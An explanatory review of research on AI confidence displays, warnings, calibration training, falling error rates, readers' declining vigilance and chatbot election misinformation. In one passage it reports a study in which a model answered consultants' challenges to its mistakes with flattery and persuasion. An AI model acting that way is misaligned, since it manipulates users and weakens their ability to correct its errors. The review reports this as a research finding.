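The largest experiment, reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), tested small labels that a company could easily add to a chatbot. Each of the 5,151 participants, all US adults who use AI, saw one chatbot answer about snake plant care, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The wrong version of the drug answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg.

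Most of the displays expressed either high or low confidence, as a label, a percentage (85% or 30%), a separate chat bubble or a sentence within the answer. The researchers attached both levels to right and wrong answers. Participants rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5 before learning whether it was right.

Ratings averaged 3.78 for right answers and 3.63 for wrong ones. Among people who saw an indication of confidence, ratings averaged 3.77 for answers shown with high confidence and 3.62 for those shown with low confidence. The confidence display therefore changed ratings about as much as correctness did, and there was no sign that its effect differed between right and wrong answers.

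Adding the two effects together gives a rough estimate for each combination:

| | High confidence shown | Low confidence shown |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 3.85 | 3.70 |
| Wrong answer | 3.69 | 3.54 |

If the display were always correct, the average ratings would be 3.85 and 3.54, a gap of about 0.3 instead of 0.15, while an always backwards display would nearly eliminate the gap. Even the perfect display wouldn't help much, because people's ratings varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 0.9. If the ratings follow a bell curve, people's AUROC would rise only from about 0.55 to 0.59.

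People might respond more strongly in everyday use. Warren and colleagues showed each participant only one answer, so nobody could compare a high-confidence answer with a low-confidence one. Participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues saw 40 answers with varied wording and reacted much more strongly. However, people who see labels every day may start to ignore them.

People also disagree about what the labels mean. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users and found that some took a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already double-checked the answer, which would be a reason for users not to check it themselves. Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

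*HILL* (Leiser, Eckhardt and colleagues, 2024) reported similar results when nine people tried mock-ups of a chatbot. Some found a coloured confidence score as easy to read as a traffic light, but others struggled to understand what went into it. Three named the score among the most helpful features, and six named links to sources.

### General warnings

A notice under every answer can't show people which ones to check, but it could make them more careful with all of them. In the 2024 experiment by Nahar and colleagues, people who saw a notice caught more of the false answers. In the sidebar experiment, a "Made with AI" banner also helped people tell true texts from false ones.

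In October 2023, 508 adults in Germany read a chatbot's answers about nanoparticles in sunscreen, some after a warning that its sources were unknown and its information might be poor. The warning had no clear effect on how much they trusted the chatbot or believed its answers. More than half the participants failed a check of whether they remembered what they had been told about the sources, but excluding those participants didn't change the result. All the answers were accurate, so the experiment couldn't test whether the warning helped people catch errors.

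Warnings may also repeat what people already know. In Villavicencio and colleagues' study, many participants who saw no display of doubt said they checked the answers anyway because they knew AI makes mistakes. A warning probably helps more when someone has never caught a chatbot in an error.

### What the successful displays have in common

Showing doubt helped more in the experiments where people could check the answers. Kim and colleagues' participants could search the web, and the programmers could run their code. Steyvers and colleagues' participants had only their own knowledge, and they made no better decisions even when the wording helped them judge the answers.

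People need more than the ability to check answers, since Villavicencio and colleagues' participants could also search the web. The model has to express doubt about the answers that are wrong, and this matters more as models improve. Kim and colleagues' hedges helped even though they were unrelated to the errors, because a hedged answer had a 50% chance of being wrong. With a model that is wrong 5% of the time, that chance would be only 5%.

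It also helps if the display points to something small enough to fix. The programmers disliked a mock-up that gave one score for a whole program, because they would still have to find the bug. An editor would have the same problem with a ten-page report marked "82% confident". A highlighted date would be more useful, as long as the tool highlights doubtful dates rather than unusual phrasing.

### A false "high confidence" label

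A high-confidence label on a wrong answer starts doing harm before anyone discovers the mistake, because it makes the answer more credible. By the estimate above, a wrong answer shown with high confidence gets a rating of 3.69, almost the same as a right answer shown with low confidence.

When Warren and colleagues' participants learned that an answer was wrong, their trust in the chatbot fell by an average of 1.4 points on a five-point scale, and it fell further if the chatbot had shown high confidence. Part of the extra fall may be the loss of the trust that the confidence display had added, but the interviews also suggest annoyance. Participants thought low confidence in a right answer was confusing but acceptable, while one said that high confidence in a wrong answer would make them "very mad" and probably stop them using AI. Witnesses who had been sure of a mistaken claim drew a similar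 reaction from mock jurors.

Warren and colleagues suggest that developers may do better to err towards showing low confidence. This would reduce false reassurance, but if most answers had a low-confidence label, the label would be little more than a general warning.

If a display had marked every highly consistent answer "high confidence" in the study of GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions, the label would usually have been right, but it would also have appeared on 60% of the models' errors. A reviewer who skipped the labelled answers instead of checking everything would have missed all of those errors.

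## Whether better models make the problem smaller

Optimists expect readers to need fewer warnings as models improve, because error rates are falling and developers can train models to admit when they don't know. Pessimists reply that the remaining errors are harder to spot, and that people check less when they seldom find one. Both could be right, because a reader's risk depends on how many errors a model makes and what share of them the reader accepts.

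### Fewer wrong answers

The best evidence for optimism comes from AA-Omniscience, the factual recall test that subtracts a point for each wrong answer but nothing for declining to answer. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported in November that even the best models scored slightly above 0, which means they gave nearly as many wrong answers as right ones. The top score later rose to 33 and then to 44. By late 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54 and Claude Opus 5.5 was second with 48. That ranking predates Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

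The table shows how often three Google models were wrong, calculated from these scores. Its last column leaves out questions that a model declined or only partly answered.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 56% | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 22% | 29% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 7% |

The share of right answers hardly changed, so nearly all the improvement came from giving fewer wrong ones. The last row may understate the improvement, because Artificial Analysis had by then removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Memorised answers don't seem to explain the scores, since 86 models did about as well on the test's private questions as on its public ones.

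A low rate of wrong answers isn't enough by itself, though. On one version of the leaderboard, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, but it is a very small model that presumably declined to answer almost every question.

Chatbots can also become less accurate when developers try to make them more helpful. NewsGuard tests chatbots with false claims from the news. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that the rate at which they repeated these claims doubled in a year, and The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* puts the increase at 18% to 35%. During that year, companies gave the chatbots web access and changed them to decline fewer prompts. NewsGuard chooses claims that are likely to mislead a chatbot, so these rates are much higher than a typical user would see.

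### Training models to state their confidence

The usual reward of 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one ignores how confident a model is. In 2025, Mehul Damani and colleagues changed the reward. Their model also states a confidence q, from 0 to 1, and earns

1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right

−q² if the answer is wrong

A wrong answer given with 90% confidence therefore costs 0.81 points, and one given with 20% confidence costs only 0.04. If the model's real chance of being right is p, its average reward is

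p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The average reward is highest when q equals p, where it is p². The model therefore does best to state its true chance of being right, and its reward grows as that chance rises. Without the point for a right answer, it could get a perfect score by writing nonsense and reporting 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues found that this training improved calibration without reducing accuracy, even on kinds of questions that the training didn't include.

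A model can be well calibrated on new questions without having learned to detect its own mistakes. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, whether they would get it right. On questions close to the training data, the models' confidence tracked their accuracy, but in other subjects it tracked how consistently they would choose the same option.

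Suppose a company trains a model this way on geography and then uses it for tax advice. If the model would pick the same wrong tax rule 95 times out of 100, it will probably report high confidence in that rule. Like semantic entropy, this training would then fail to flag errors that the model repeats. Yax and colleagues also found that models learned to track consistency early in training. They learned to track accuracy later, and this ability never extended far beyond the training questions. A developer who tests only on similar questions will therefore overestimate how well the model's confidence reflects its accuracy on other questions.

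### Are the remaining errors more confident?

Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) brought wide attention to the idea that AI now makes fewer errors but states them more confidently. At least one summary of the article credits the idea to a study, but none of the several studies Axios cites measured it. The article also relies on an interview with Dan Klein, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of an AI company.

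A Yale School of Medicine study found that AI drafts of clinical notes often left out details such as how long symptoms had lasted. In a Harvard study, when consultants challenged a model's mistakes, it responded with flattery and other kinds of persuasion. A third study found that service workers failed to check AI text mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. These findings are good reasons to worry about checking, but none of the studies compares the tone of wrong answers from older and newer models.

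Other evidence on tone is mixed. Models now rarely include medical disclaimers, but the reasoning models that Michael and colleagues tested were well calibrated about lifespans. The claim that models are stating their errors more confidently is therefore plausible but unproven.

### Are they harder to spot?

People have trouble with subtle errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an AI agent that wrote code. They ran tests and inspected the results, but often didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect, and sometimes misread the evidence they had. Defects were much harder to detect in some tasks than in others, but participants were about equally confident on all the tasks.

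*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports a similar problem with an agent that operates a computer. People missed small errors with serious consequences when they read a long log of the agent's steps. A new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster. The display also made them more confident, but it did not make them more accurate overall.

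Neither study compared successive models, so they can't show that errors are getting subtler. They probably are, though, because developers can find and fix obvious errors most easily. Readers in the 2024 study by Nahar and colleagues caught small inventions only about half as often as large ones. So if a new version of a model made only small errors, equally careful readers would catch a smaller share of them.

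### Searching for rare things

Readers may also become less careful. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for targets in simulated baggage scans. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of the targets when half the scans contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*.

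One cause is habit. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* explains that people who nearly always answer "absent" start to do so faster, sometimes before they have found a target that is there. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that the effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport screeners, and in drivers looking for road hazards.

The effect is hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues later tried several remedies, including having two people search together and making searchers respond more slowly. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that helped was an occasional burst of frequent targets with feedback, and it also caused more false alarms. An employer could imitate this by planting known errors in AI drafts. However, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting test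 cases among breast scans did not improve detection compared with having two people read each scan.

Nobody seems to have shown the low-prevalence effect in people reading AI text. Marcoccia and colleagues varied whether people had access to an AI, not how rare its errors were. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that accurate AI output could take more effort to verify because people miss rare errors, but it relies on research on human inspectors for the effect. The closest experiment on text may be Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock's 2018 study, in which people handling email detected a smaller share of malicious messages when those messages were rarer.

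*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a scan stays on the screen until the expert moves on, unlike the brief signals in older experiments on vigilance. A reviewer of an AI report can also take as long as needed. But a screener knows roughly what a weapon looks like, whereas a wrong date looks like a right one. Reviewers may have to open a source to find the error, so the rarity of errors could mainly affect how often they bother to open one.

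Research on other kinds of automation gives some reason to doubt the worst predictions. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people rely more on automation as it becomes more reliable, but less than its reliability justifies. If that holds for chatbots, some users will keep checking answers more than they need to.

### When fewer errors outweigh less checking

Suppose a model's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, while the share of errors that readers catch falls from 50% to 10%.

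| | Errors per 100 answers | Caught | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| New model | 2 | 0.2 | 1.8 |

Each error is now much harder to catch, but readers accept 64% fewer errors. Even if they caught none, they would accept only 2. The baggage experiment has the same pattern. In 1,000 scans, people would miss 35 of 500 targets (7%) when targets are common and 3 of 10 (30%) when they are rare.

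A better model can still leave readers worse off if it improves only slightly or if they used to check very carefully. If the error rate had fallen only to 6%, readers who caught 10% of the errors would accept 5.4 per 100 answers, slightly more than before. A pharmacist who caught 90% of the old model's errors would have accepted only 1 per 100 answers, so catching only 10% of the new model's errors would raise that to 1.8.

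The number of errors people accept also depends on how many questions they ask. If they ask the new model three times as many, they accept 5.4 errors for every 5 they accepted before. *Flow-by-Flow* describes an agency where AI triples the number of applications and better screening halves the error rate, so the number of harmful approvals rises by half.

Checking less can also be reasonable. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a reviewer who wants to minimise the total time spent on checking, repairs and the consequences of missed errors. A draft has at most one error that matters, and the chance that it has one is q. Finding an error takes κ minutes on average, repairing it takes R minutes, and missing it costs c minutes later. The best checking time is then

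V = κ × ln(q / q†), where q† = κ / (c − R)

If q is below q†, checking isn't worth the time. With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, q† is about 0.85%. The table applies these figures to a reviewer who knows the true error rate and to one who thinks it is ten times lower.

| Reviewer | Old model (10% wrong) | New model (2% wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the error rate | 12.3 minutes, misses 0.85 errors per 100 drafts | 4.3 minutes, misses 0.85 |
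| Thinks it is ten times lower | 0.8 minutes, misses 8.5 | No checking, misses 2 |

With the better model, the well-informed reviewer's catch rate falls from about 92% to 58%, but the number of errors that get through doesn't rise because the model makes fewer. The better model saves this reviewer time without reducing the errors that get through. The overconfident reviewer hardly checks either model's answers, so switching to the better model prevents most of the errors that used to get through.

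Lijo tested part of this on an AI reviewer, a version of Claude that checked company briefs containing nine figures each. In truth, 30% of the briefs contained an error. When Lijo told the reviewer that only 3% did, it looked up about seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of the briefs. It let none through when given the true rate. People may not respond to stated error rates as literally as a model does, and they seldom know the rate. To be 95% confident that an error rate is below 0.85%, someone would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors.

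### How much depends on the product

Readers can't assume that progress on a leaderboard applies to the chatbot they use. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven AI products on common voter questions. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) reports that 13.9% of a sample of October answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and that 5.9% could have caused someone to miss a deadline or skip a required step.

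The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. NPR reported in November that Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the company's developer interface. The nonprofit said it got similar results on the web.

Claude models are among the best on AA-Omniscience, so a high score for recalling facts doesn't guarantee reliable answers about voting. Voting rules change, and a product that doesn't look up the current ones can give last year's deadline. The products also failed to answer 32% of the voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

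A separate review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides found error rates as high as 48%, Wilkins (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*. Products also change without notice. While States United was working on *AI and Elections*, Google's AI began to replace some written summaries with lists of links, especially for election questions. Someone who had learned how far to trust the summaries would have had to learn this again for the new format.

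### What would settle it

The most useful figure would be the number of errors readers accept per 100 answers to ordinary questions, measured for each new model. The optimists are right about the risk of any one answer if this number keeps falling, and the pessimists are right if it levels off or rises while error rates fall. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between 5 and 1.8 accepted errors per 100 would require about 500 answers from each model.

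Researchers would need two further experiments to find out why the figure changed. To see whether errors are getting subtler, they could mix errors from old and new models into the same proportion of right answers and compare how many of each kind readers catch. To see whether readers become careless when errors are rare, they could show two groups the same errors, with few right answers mixed in for one group and many for the other. Both experiments should record how often readers opened a source and how often they rejected right answers.

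The claim about confidence needs a different measurement. Researchers would ask successive models the same questions and count how often each model hedges when it is wrong, hedges when it is right, and declines to answer. If the gap between the two hedging rates shrinks and models decline less often when they don't know, the remaining errors are harder to recognise from the text. Developers could publish these counts with every release, since they already run thousands of test questions and would only have to keep the full answers as well as the scores.
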